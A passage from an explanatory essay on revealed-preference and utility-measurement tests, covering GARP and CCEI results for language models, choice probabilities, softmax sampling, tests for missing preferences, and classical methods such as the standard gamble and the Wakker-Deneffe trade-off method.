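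The standard wording gave prices as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues changed this to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget the same, the model's scores fell in all four tasks. People's scores also fell in some tasks, but by less. In the risk task, the model almost stopped responding to prices, with the correlation between relative prices and relative quantities going from −0.98 to −0.05. Its average CCEI was still 0.90, so a score of 0.9 on these budgets is weak evidence of utility maximisation. The table reports a separate score for each wording. Pooling a model's purchases under both wordings could lower its CCEI but not raise it, because it would add opportunities for contradiction.

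In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 on both. Two much smaller models did slightly worse: Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.953 on risk and 0.968 on social, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.980 and 0.994. Each model could see its earlier answers in these conversations. When Wang and colleagues instead put all 25 tasks in a single prompt, the two small models became less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not. The small models also did worse when they had to choose from a list of 21 allocations.

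The evidence on personas conflicts. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as people of different ages, genders, ethnicities, education levels and occupations, and found no significant effect on the CCEI. But Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found that expert roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Neither result shows whether a model has the same preferences in every role, which is a stronger property than consistency within each role.

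Training may also affect test results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of revealed-preference tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision. It adds that no study has yet run GARP checks on models trained with any of several newer methods for learning from human preferences.

None of these experiments tests expected utility. In August 2026, Andrews wrote that nobody appeared to have run SARSEU or a related test on language-model data. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies risky portfolios, but its models choose between two portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, and SARSEU needs purchases at known prices. The risk tasks of Chen and Wang have the right form, with two assets, known prices and a 50% chance for each, so a researcher could apply the stricter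 test for stated probabilities to the existing answers. An experiment on subjective beliefs would need to replace the stated 50% with an event whose probability the model must estimate, such as rain.

### Penalties for evaluation and training

Andrews proposes using the shortfalls 1 − CCEI and 1 − E, along with the Dutch-book profit for stated probabilities, as penalties. A developer would generate budgets, collect the model's purchases and compute the penalty, which could serve as a benchmark score or an extra term in the training objective. Because GARP and SARSEU are exact conditions, a model whose purchases satisfy one of them cannot fail any other test of the same hypothesis on the same purchases. At fixed prices, both shortfalls change continuously as the model adjusts its purchases, provided all amounts are positive, so training can reward small improvements.

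The choice of budgets would affect how many contradictions the penalties detect. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new problems based on earlier penalties. This model could learn to make budget lines cross near the purchases it predicts, where a contradiction is most likely. He would also include several descriptions of the same problem and count contradictions between them, which would penalise the kind of inconsistency that rewording prices may have caused in GPT-3.5.

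It is less clear what a model would learn from such training, because both penalties fall to zero if it divides every budget equally or if it maximises a harmful utility function. Andrews therefore treats the penalties as a complement to other training signals. He also warns that penalising departures from SEU would train away ambiguity aversion, which some developers might want in a system that faces unknown odds. Those developers could base the penalty on weaker axioms, but more kinds of inconsistency would then go unpenalised.

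## Telling noise, indifference and missing preferences apart

So far, each recorded choice has counted as a preference, but an agent that faces the same question several times may answer it differently. Suppose a tester asks a language model to choose between the rain bet and the sun bet in 100 separate conversations, and it picks the rain bet 60 times. At least five explanations are possible:

- Noise: the model ranks the rain bet higher, but sometimes picks the sun bet by chance.
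- A mixture of rankings: the model ranks the rain bet higher in some conversations and the sun bet higher in others.
- Indifference: the model ranks the bets as equally good, and something other than preference settles each choice.
- A missing preference: the model does not rank the two bets at all.
- Presentation: the choice depends on the wording or on which bet comes first.

Only the first explanation clearly justifies recording a preference for the rain bet. The sample is also so small that a model equally likely to pick either bet would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Even a much larger sample with the same split would not rule out indifference, because the theory does not require an indifferent agent to pick both options equally often.

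### Cycles in choice probabilities

Because people often choose differently when they face the same pair again, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, worked with choice probabilities. Write p(a, b) for the probability that an agent picks a over b. If we say that the agent weakly prefers a when this probability is at least one half, transitivity becomes weak stochastic transitivity:

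$$p(a,b)\ge\tfrac12 \ \text{ and }\ p(b,c)\ge\tfrac12 \quad\text{imply}\quad p(a,c)\ge\tfrac12.$$

Tversky designed gambles to make people violate this condition. In one set of five, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning it rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 will pick the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles. But they may notice the difference between 7/24 and 11/24 and pick the last gamble over the first, which completes a cycle. Tversky reported that people's choices formed such cycles consistently and predictably under the right conditions.

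Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober pointed out in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) that violating weak stochastic transitivity does not imply having intransitive preferences. To see why, suppose a language model adopts one of three personas at random in each conversation, with equal probability:

| Persona | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain bet | Sun bet | Sure 40 |
| 2 | Sun bet | Sure 40 | Rain bet |
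| 3 | Sure 40 | Rain bet | Sun bet |

Each persona's ranking is transitive and fits expected utility for some beliefs about the weather and some utility of 40 dollars. But the model picks the rain bet over the sun bet (personas 1 and 3), the sun bet over the sure 40 (personas 1 and 2), and the sure 40 over the rain bet (personas 2 and 3), each with probability 2/3. The pooled choices therefore form a cycle.

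A better test for mixtures of rankings is the triangle inequality:

$$1\le p(a,b)+p(b,c)+p(c,a)\le 2.$$

Any strict ranking of three options a, b and c meets one or two of these three conditions: a above b, b above c, and c above a. A mixture's probabilities for the three conditions are averages over such rankings, so their sum must lie between 1 and 2. The persona example gives exactly 2, so it satisfies the inequality. In an experiment, though, sampling error would push the observed sum above 2 about half the time, so the tester needs a statistical test that allows for this.

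Choice probabilities can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity even when no mixture of rankings fits them. Suppose p(a, b) and p(b, c) are both 0.9 and p(a, c) is 0.6. The majority choices are transitive, but p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) = 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the maximum of 2 for any mixture of rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many studies designed to elicit intransitive choices were consistent with mixtures of transitive rankings. An earlier analysis had found that Tversky's own data satisfied the triangle inequality. The debate has continued. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's lottery task and found that a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time fitted most individuals' choices very well. Many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the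 way the model predicted.

Both findings can hold because a noisy agent can satisfy the triangle inequality even if its underlying preference is cyclic. An agent with a single cyclic preference that picks the wrong option a third of the time would produce exactly the same probabilities as the three personas. If it made mistakes only 10% of the time, the three probabilities would sum to 2.7 and the test would detect the cycle.

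Joint patterns of answers are more informative. If the model keeps one persona for a whole conversation, its answers to all three questions in that conversation will never form a cycle. The noisy cyclic agent's answers would form a cycle in a third of conversations, assuming its mistakes are independent. Since a language model may match its later answers to its earlier ones, the tester could wait until the model has taken on a persona, copy the conversation, and ask each question in a separate copy.

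*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the mixture idea to open-weight models. The models judge which of two jokes is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, and which of two cities has more people, and they also answer questions about atomic half-lives. Each pair appears in both orders and in several wordings. A mixture of orderings could reflect varying tastes in jokes, but for city populations, which have only one correct ordering, it would more likely come from uncertain knowledge.

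### Why softmax sampling proves little

In a random utility model, an agent maximises a utility that varies randomly from choice to choice. Language models fit this description automatically when they answer with one token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

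$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token i and τ is the sampling temperature. Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster include a proof in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is exactly the same as adding a random shock $\tau\varepsilon_i$ to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. The shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution. With two options, the difference between two such shocks has a logistic distribution, so the model picks A over B with probability

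$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\tau}}.$$

A 60–40 split at temperature 1 corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.41. The same gap would produce a 69–31 split at temperature 0.5, and the split would approach 100–0 as the temperature approached zero. How often the model changes its answer therefore depends partly on a setting that the tester controls.

The proof works for any logits, including those of an untrained network with random parameters, so it is no evidence that the model has stable preferences. Within one prompt, the logits rank the options transitively because they are numbers. But the rain bet may have a different logit when the alternative is the sun bet than when the alternative is the sure 40. The choices across three prompts can then form a cycle, even though each follows the softmax formula.

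It would be a substantial claim that an agent has a fixed utility for each bet, whatever the prompt. If it did, its softmax choices would satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. They would also fit a mixture of rankings, because softmax is equivalent to adding a random shock to each utility and picking the highest total, and each draw of the shocks ranks all the options. So choice frequencies for pairs cannot always distinguish a fixed ranking with noise from a ranking that varies.

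The single-token formula does not directly apply when a model reasons before it answers. Each sample of reasoning may make the final token almost certain, while different samples lead to different answers. The variation in answers would then look more like a mixture of rankings than like noise in the last step.

### Six diagnostics on portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster test whether models' utilities stay stable across prompts. In June 2026, they asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. For the seven open-weight models, they read the logits directly. For most of the diagnostics on the five proprietary models, they estimated choice probabilities from repeated answers. Each diagnostic gives a score from 0 to 1.

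| Diagnostic | What earns a high score | Average scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the listed labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two labels for the same portfolio are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Gradually improving a portfolio moves it from below a reference portfolio to above it | 1.000 for all |
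| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios do not form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves the odds between those two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The paper's text gives the lowest transitivity score as 0.957, but its table of results lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The models did worst on reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they picked the same label more than 95% of the time when choosing between identical portfolios. A 60–40 split would have scored 0.8. There is no reason to prefer either of two identical portfolios, so even a nearly unanimous choice does not necessarily reflect a preference.

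An independence score of 0.5 means that the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. That could raise the probability of choosing one of them over the other from 97% to 99%, which hardly matters, or from 40% to 67%, which makes it the more likely choice. The score also depends on how strongly a model responds to the portfolios. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score and the weakest response to differences in return and risk, while Gemma 4 had the worst score and the strongest response. A model that always chose uniformly at random from the listed options would score 1 on independence, reflexivity and completeness, though it would fail monotonicity.

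The perfect continuity scores are weak evidence because the test checks only a few points on each path. A model whose choice probability jumped from 1% to 99% between two neighbouring points would pass.

#### What the completeness score measures

Buchanan and Foster's completeness index measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the labels on the menu, not whether the model ranks every pair of options. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens, which may have nothing to do with its preferences. A model that has no preference but always follows the instruction to answer "A or B only" would score 1. If it instead answered that it could not compare the portfolios, its score would fall, although that answer would be more informative than a forced pick.

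#### Correcting for position

Buchanan and Foster present most pairs in both orders and use the results to remove the effect of position. Suppose a model picks the rain bet 80% of the time when the prompt lists it first (odds of 4) and 40% of the time when the prompt lists it second (odds of 2/3). Averaging the log-odds gives corrected odds of about 1.63, or a probability of about 62%. Listing the bet first multiplies these odds by about 2.45, and listing it second divides them by the same number.

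The correction assumes that position has a constant effect, but the effect varied with the portfolios. For Qwen3-8B, the estimated effect favoured the first option on one set of menus and the second option on another. The transitivity scores use corrected values, so they do not measure how often a user who asked each question in only one order would see a cycle.

In the paper's appendix, the seven open-weight models sometimes picked the same position in both orders, and thus chose different portfolios. They never did this in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was clearly better, but they did it in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of pairs that the fitted utility function rated as equal. Presentation order therefore matters most where a tester would look for indifference or a missing preference. These results contradict the paper's main text, which says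 that models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical.

When Buchanan and Foster had four models explain their reasoning before answering, the estimated position effect grew in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth. In Llama-3.1-8B, being first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 1.2 without reasoning and by about 14 with it.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow two specified utility functions. When they trained mainly on the utility values, the independence scores were 0.59 and 0.36. Adding penalties for position effects and for reacting to a worse third option raised them to 0.80 and 0.95. Training a model to follow a utility function on pairs was therefore not enough to keep its choices stable when the menu changed.

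### Helzner's sensitivity parameter

To measure how closely an agent's choices track expected utility, Helzner gives option r the choice probability

$$P(r)=\frac{e^{\alpha\eta_r}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\eta_j}},$$

where $\eta_r$ is the option's expected utility and the sum covers the options on the menu. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. At α = 0, the agent picks at random. As α grows, it picks the option with the highest expected utility more and more reliably.

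If the rain bet has an expected utility of 0.4 and the sun bet has 0.2, an α of about 2 produces a 60–40 split. If their expected utilities differ by only 0.02, the same split requires an α of about 20. The tester can directly infer only the product of α and the difference in expected utility from the choices. To estimate α itself, the tester needs a model of the agent's beliefs and utilities.

Beliefs and utilities are harder to recover because expected utility multiplies them. A bet that pays 40 dollars in rain and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.2 whether P(rain) = 0.4 and u(40) = 0.5 or P(rain) = 0.5 and u(40) = 0.4. In principle, a tester can separate them by adding lotteries with stated probabilities. Helzner proves that enough varied lotteries make the utilities identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them uniquely.

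With realistic amounts of data, the lotteries hardly helped. Helzner simulated agents with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters. Replacing 25 of 50 choices under uncertainty with choices between lotteries narrowed the typical range of uncertainty about utilities by only 0.8% and did not detectably improve the estimate of α. Doubling the number of choices under uncertainty from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by about 27%.

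#### The two-by-two application

Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, choosing which insurance claim to investigate and choosing between gambles on urns. The models first wrote an assessment of each option and then chose from menus of two to four of these options. Helzner collected 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures and estimated how α changed as the temperature rose.

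| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% credible interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's choices tracked the fitted expected utilities less closely at higher temperatures on both tasks. This would be expected because raising the temperature in the softmax formula shrinks the log-odds between any two tokens, but temperature also affected the written assessments. Claude's results were inconclusive. On the claims task, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The table is therefore weak evidence that the two models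 respond differently to temperature.

The application could not recover the models' beliefs at all. The belief part of Helzner's statistical model had 64 adjustable quantities for the claims and 96 for the urns, but the 30 options in each task give only 29 independent differences in expected utility to determine them, so collecting more choices among the same options would not help.

A low α also does not show that noise caused the variation because, as Helzner acknowledges, the agent could be maximising something other than expected utility or its preferences could be changing during the experiment. At temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no randomness, GPT-4o's estimated α on the urn task was only about 110 rather than unlimited. The assumptions built into the estimate partly explain this, but systematic choices that the fitted utilities do not explain would also keep α low.

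### Testing for a missing preference

Consistent answers to a repeated forced choice do not establish that an agent has a preference. An agent without one might always pick the first option listed, or fall back on a secondary rule, as in Levi's account of the Allais choices.

The small-improvement test can distinguish indifference from a missing preference. Suppose an agent seems to prefer neither the rain bet (A) nor the sure 40 (B). The tester creates A+, which pays one dollar more than A in every state, and confirms that the agent prefers A+ to A. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require it to prefer A+ to B. If it still prefers neither A+ nor B, it was not indifferent, so its preferences are incomplete. The test develops Savage's suggestion of a small bonus.

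Noise complicates the test. Suppose the agent picks A over B 60% of the time and A+ over A 95% of the time. If each option had a single value and the choices followed a softmax with constant noise, the odds would multiply:

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}=28.5.$$

The agent should then pick A+ over B about 97% of the time. If it does so only 62% of the time, this model is wrong, but the agent may still have a complete ranking. A+ beats A in every state, so the two are easy to compare, but choosing between the rain bet and the sure 40 requires a trade-off. The agent's choices may be noisier when the comparison is harder.

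A mixture of rankings can also produce this result. If the agent strongly prefers A in 60% of conversations and strongly prefers B in the rest, an extra dollar will hardly change its choices. The test is more useful in combination with two others:

| Cause of the 60–40 split | Swapping the order | Adding a small bonus to one option | Fixing the model's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | No change | Modest shift towards the improved option | Split remains |
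| Mixture of rankings | No change | Little change | Nearly unanimous choices, if roles caused the mixture |
| Indifference | May change the split | Large shift towards the improved option | Split may remain |
| Missing preference | May change the split | Little change | Split may remain |
| Presentation effect | Changes the split | Depends on the size of the effect | Order still matters |

These are tendencies, and several causes may operate together. A tester should also try larger bonuses, because an agent with a complete but noisy ranking is likely to choose the improved option more often as the bonus grows, whereas an agent with a missing preference may respond little until the bonus passes some threshold. With few observations, the two patterns could look alike.

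#### Third options and postponed choices

Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok generalised the idea in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006). They let a choice rule select several acceptable options from a menu. An agent that finds both A and B acceptable may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. If it is indifferent, A and B are interchangeable in comparisons with other options. If the agent rejects A when C is available but still finds B acceptable alongside C, A and B are not interchangeable, so the agent's preference between them is missing. In the small-improvement test, C is A+.

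An experimenter who sees one pick at a time does not observe every option the agent finds acceptable. Repeating the question can reveal more of them, but a rare pick could be a mistake, and an agent with a fixed tie-breaking rule may never pick some acceptable options.

In *Are Preferences Complete?* (2006), Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let human subjects pay a small cost to postpone a choice between risky and safe options. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, because choosing either option immediately avoids the cost. Someone who cannot yet compare the options may pay to keep both available. The researchers concluded that their subjects' preferences were significantly incomplete.

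A tester could offer a reinforcement-learning agent a third door that leads back to the same two doors with slightly lower rewards. Using it might indicate a missing preference, or it might mean that training had never taught the agent to avoid delays. With a language model, the tester would have to decide whether postponing the choice allows further reasoning. If it does, even a model that expects to reach a complete ranking could have a reason to accept a loss in order to postpone.

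#### Letting language models decline to choose

Experiments on language models have used a simpler method. *Mind the Gap* (2026) presents models with moral dilemmas and lets them answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing one of two actions. It reports how often models give these neutral answers but excludes them from its rankings, which therefore describe only the comparisons where the model chose an action.

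The two neutral answers do not clearly separate indifference from a missing preference. In the prompt, "Equal" means that both actions are equally valid or invalid, and "Depends" means "It depends / cannot decide". A model could choose "Depends" because it cannot compare the actions, or because it would have a clear preference only if given one more fact. A tester could slightly improve one action and ask again. If the labels match the model's preferences, the model should usually choose the improved action in the "Equal" cases but remain undecided in many of the "Depends" cases.

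If a model gives few neutral answers, that is also only weak evidence that its preferences are complete. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare bundles of goods using a description of preferences that does not always determine the answer. In a check, two models almost never gave the correct response, "can't decide", on the undetermined comparisons, although they correctly answered every matched comparison that had a definite answer. Describing the preferences in ordinary language made no difference. The preferences in these questions were stated in the prompt, but a model that rarely answers "can't decide" about those may be just as unlikely to give that answer about its own.

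## Measuring utilities and beliefs with gambles

Even an agent with stable preferences may reveal little about its utilities and probabilities, because each strict choice gives the tester only an inequality. Helzner also found that fitting both utilities and probabilities to ordinary choices separates the two poorly. Classical measurement methods use indifference between options, which gives an equation. Most of them use gambles for which either the probabilities or the utilities drop out of that equation.

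We can compare the methods using an agent that maximises expected utility and has utility √x for x dollars. The tester doesn't know this function and has to recover it, except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary.

### Standard gambles and certainty equivalents

The standard gamble is a procedure for measuring utility, based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. The tester sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, then looks for the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise. For a sure 36 dollars, this agent's p is 0.6, so u(36) = 0.6.

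The certainty-equivalent method fixes the probability and varies the sure amount until the agent is indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between a 50% chance of 100 dollars and a sure 25 dollars, then u(25) = 0.5 on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The tester can then find the sure amounts the agent values equally to fifty-fifty gambles between 0 and 25 dollars and between 25 and 100 dollars. If these amounts are 6.25 and 56.25 dollars, their utilities are 0.25 and 0.75.

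Both methods assume that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and takes stated probabilities at face value. If the agent treated a 50% chance as a 40% chance, it would accept 16 dollars in place of the 50% chance of 100 dollars. The tester would then record u(16) = 0.5 and conclude that the agent's utility curve bends more than it does.

An agent with nothing at stake may have no reason to answer carefully. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a payment rule that gives it a reason. The tester gives the agent a ticket for the gamble, asks for its lowest selling price, and draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the agent sells and receives the offer. Otherwise it keeps the ticket. The stated price determines whether the agent sells but not the sale price, so its best answer is its certainty equivalent,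 which is 25 dollars for the 50% chance of 100. If it asked for 36, it would have to refuse an offer of 30, and if it asked for 16, it might have to sell for 20.

This reasoning depends on the independence axiom, because the random offer makes the ticket part of a larger gamble. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that an agent that violates independence may do best by stating some other price. The penalty for a wrong price is also small. If offers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 dollars, asking for 36 dollars instead of 25 lowers this agent's expected utility by only about 0.8%.

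#### The Harvard experiment

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee used a version of these methods at Harvard in 1949, as Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Their subjects could accept or refuse a gamble on a roll of five dice. If they accepted, they would win a stated sum or lose 5 cents. Mosteller and Nogee counted a subject as indifferent to a gamble if he accepted it half the time. They set the utility of refusing to 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents to −1, so if a subject was indifferent to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize had a utility of 2. They varied the prize rather than the odds because people are more familiar with money than with probabilities.

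Mosteller and Nogee obtained a utility curve for all but one subject. The students' curves tended to show risk aversion, while the curves of a group of National Guardsmen tended to show a taste for risk. When Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices between more complicated gambles, the predictions were right in direction but less accurate than they had hoped.

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, made three criticisms of this design. First, almost every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so a taste for gambling itself would distort the curves. Second, the calculation assumed that subjects believed the stated odds. The same data would yield subjective probabilities if one instead assumed that utility was proportional to money, and there was no evidence for preferring either assumption. Third, the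 procedure did not systematically check whether the numbers measured anything.

### Ramsey's event of probability one half

Frank Ramsey had proposed a method that doesn't need stated probabilities in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. It starts from an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth matters to the agent only because of the prizes that depend on it. Suppose the agent prefers x to y, but is indifferent between "x if the proposition is true, y if it is false" and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. An expected-utility maximiser must then give the proposition a probability of one half, since otherwise it would prefer the gamble that made x more likely.

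With such an event, the tester can compare differences in utility. If the agent is indifferent between "a if the event occurs, d otherwise" and "b if the event occurs, c otherwise", the probability cancels, which leaves

$$u(a)-u(b)=u(c)-u(d),$$

as MacBride and Marion (2019) show in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*. The square-root agent is indifferent between a fifty-fifty gamble on 256 or 100 dollars and a sure 169. Here b and c are both 169, so 169 lies halfway between 100 and 256 in utility.

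Besides expected utility, the method assumes that a neutral event exists and that there are enough outcomes to fill the gaps in the utility scale. Philosophers have often questioned ethical neutrality. The practical problem in experiments is that an agent may like one side of a coin more than the other. To guard against this, Davidson and colleagues used a die marked with nonsense syllables instead of numbers, and tested whether subjects were indifferent to swapping the prizes.

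### Checking that a utility exists

A standard gamble produces a number from any agent that answers the question. If each number comes from a single question, no set of answers can contradict the assumption that the agent has a utility function. Testing that assumption requires further questions whose answers would follow from the earlier ones if the assumption were true.

Milton Friedman and Savage suggested such a check in 1948, and Moscati illustrates it with sums of money. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure $600 and a gamble that pays $1,000 with 60% probability and $500 otherwise. It is also indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a gamble that pays $10,000 with 20% probability and $500 otherwise. Replacing the $1,000 in the first gamble with the second gamble gives a combined gamble that pays $10,000 with 12% probability and $500 otherwise. The agent should therefore be indifferent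 between a sure $600 and the combined gamble.

#### The Stanford experiment

Davidson and colleagues ran an experiment with nineteen students in 1954 and published it in 1957 as a book, *Decision Making*. They assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and 1 to winning 6 cents, then looked for four more amounts with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5, so that all six would be equally spaced in utility. Four indifferences are enough to find these amounts, but their hypothesis required thirteen to hold, so the other nine served as checks.

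To see how one of the checks works, suppose a subject facing fifty-fifty gambles gives two answers, with amounts in cents:

- "Win 6 or lose 14" is exactly as good as losing 4 for certain.
- "Win 6 or lose 4" is exactly as good as "win 16 or lose 14".

Under expected utility, these answers imply

$$u(6)+u(-14)=2u(-4),$$
$$u(6)+u(-4)=u(16)+u(-14).$$

Adding the equations and cancelling common terms leaves 2u(6) = u(16) + u(−4). The subject should therefore be indifferent between a sure 6 cents and "win 16 or lose 4". If he strictly prefers the sure 6 cents, no utility function fits his three answers. Without the third question, the experimenters would have assigned a utility of −3 to −14 cents and 3 to 16 cents, and noticed nothing wrong.

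*A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) gives axioms from which one can measure probability and utility separately, using only finitely many amounts. One axiom is structural, since it requires the amounts to be equally spaced in utility. Experimenters try to satisfy it by choosing suitable amounts.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that utility can be measured in this way for some individuals under appropriate circumstances. They treated each subject as a separate experiment and did not claim that this was true of most people. Davidson and Suppes later tried the method on seven music students, with classical records as prizes. According to Moscati, the students made so many intransitive choices that it was hard even to rank the records, probably because most of the students found them too similar.

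### The trade-off method

The methods described so far need either stated probabilities or an event of probability one half. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced a method that works with any event A, provided the agent assigns A a positive probability that stays the same throughout.

The tester picks two side payoffs, here 9 and 0 dollars, and a starting amount of 100. The agent then answers a chain of questions:

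1. For what amount x₁ is "x₁ if A, otherwise 0" exactly as good as "100 if A, otherwise 9"?
2. For what amount x₂ is "x₂ if A, otherwise 0" exactly as good as "x₁ if A, otherwise 9"?

Each further question starts from the previous answer. In effect, the tester asks how much more the agent would need to win on A to make up for losing the side payoff of 9. If A has a probability of one half, the square-root agent's first answer must satisfy

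$$\tfrac12\sqrt{x_1}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0}=\tfrac12\sqrt{100}+\tfrac12\sqrt{9},$$

so √x₁ = 13 and x₁ = 169. The same calculation gives √x₂ = 13 + 3 = 16, so x₂ = 256. The amounts 100, 169 and 256 have utilities of 10, 13 and 16, which are equally spaced. The dollar gaps of 69 and 87 show the tester that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

The tester can conclude that the spacing is equal without knowing the probability of A. For any utility function, the two answers imply

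$$P(A)\,[u(x_1)-u(100)]=(1-P(A))\,[u(9)-u(0)],$$
$$P(A)\,[u(x_2)-u(x_1)]=(1-P(A))\,[u(9)-u(0)].$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and dividing by P(A) leaves u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(100). The probability affects only the size of the steps:

| P(A) | x₁ | x₂ | Utilities of 100, x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 169 | 256 | 10, 13, 16 |
| 0.6 | 144 | 196 | 10, 12, 14 |
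| 0.75 | 121 | 144 | 10, 11, 12 |

The spacing also stays equal if the agent distorts probabilities. An agent that treats a 50% chance as if it were 40% gives answers of 210.25 and 361, whose utilities are 14.5 and 19. Some theories let the distortion depend on which payoff in a gamble is larger. Wakker and Deneffe prove that the method remains valid under these theories if the side payoffs are either both below all the measured amounts, as 0 and 9 are here, or both above them.

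The method works even if money is worth more to the agent when A occurs. It then measures the utility of money given A, and a second chain can measure it given that A does not occur. But the tester cannot compare the units of the two scales, so the agent's probabilities remain unknown.

#### Errors in the chain

Because each question starts from the previous answer, an early error affects all the later amounts. Suppose the agent answers 196 instead of 169, which is one unit of utility too high, and makes no further mistakes. Its next answers will be 289 instead of 256 and 400 instead of 361. The error stays at one unit of utility but grows from 27 to 39 dollars. The tester would treat 100, 196, 289 and 400 as equally spaced in utility, though the steps between them are 4, 3 and 3 units. If every answer adds an independent error of the same typical size in utility, the typical total error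 in the fourth answer is twice that in the first.

A tester can check the chain with different side payoffs. The agent first names the amount S for which "169 if A, otherwise 16" is as good as "100 if A, otherwise S". The square-root agent answers 49. The tester then asks whether "256 if A, otherwise 16" is as good as "169 if A, otherwise 49". Expected utility requires that it is, because each step on A is again worth the difference between the two side payoffs. An agent that answered 196 by mistake and then 289 would fail a check of this kind, because the two steps differ in utility. Wakker and Deneffe point out that, in theory, some trade-off questions will expose an inconsistency in any agent that violates expected utility.

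#### Three methods compared

Wakker and Deneffe tried all three methods on 54 people, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between operations. How long they would live depended on the operation and the disease, and they did not know the exact probability of either disease. The trade-off chain started at 6 years of life and took four steps, with side payoffs of 2 and 5 years. The table shows averages for 41 people, or 20 for the standard gamble. On its scale, 6 years has a utility of 0 and the last amount in each person's chain has a utility of 1.

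| Utility from the trade-off method | Years, trade-off method | Years, certainty equivalents | Standard-gamble utility of the trade-off years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

If these people had maximised expected utility, the two columns of years would agree, and the last column would match the first. All the differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment with imaginary investments, certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the trade-off results, but the standard gamble again gave higher utilities.

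Wakker and Deneffe attribute the gaps to people's excessive liking for certainty, which affects both older methods, and to the extra attention people pay to probabilities when they have to answer with one. This explanation would favour the trade-off method, but the experiment has no independent measure of the true utilities. Every subject answered the trade-off questions first, and the other questions reused those answers, so order or carried-over errors may account for part of the gaps. The analysis also left out four people because no lifespan was long enough to balance the last gamble in their chain.

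### Measuring beliefs

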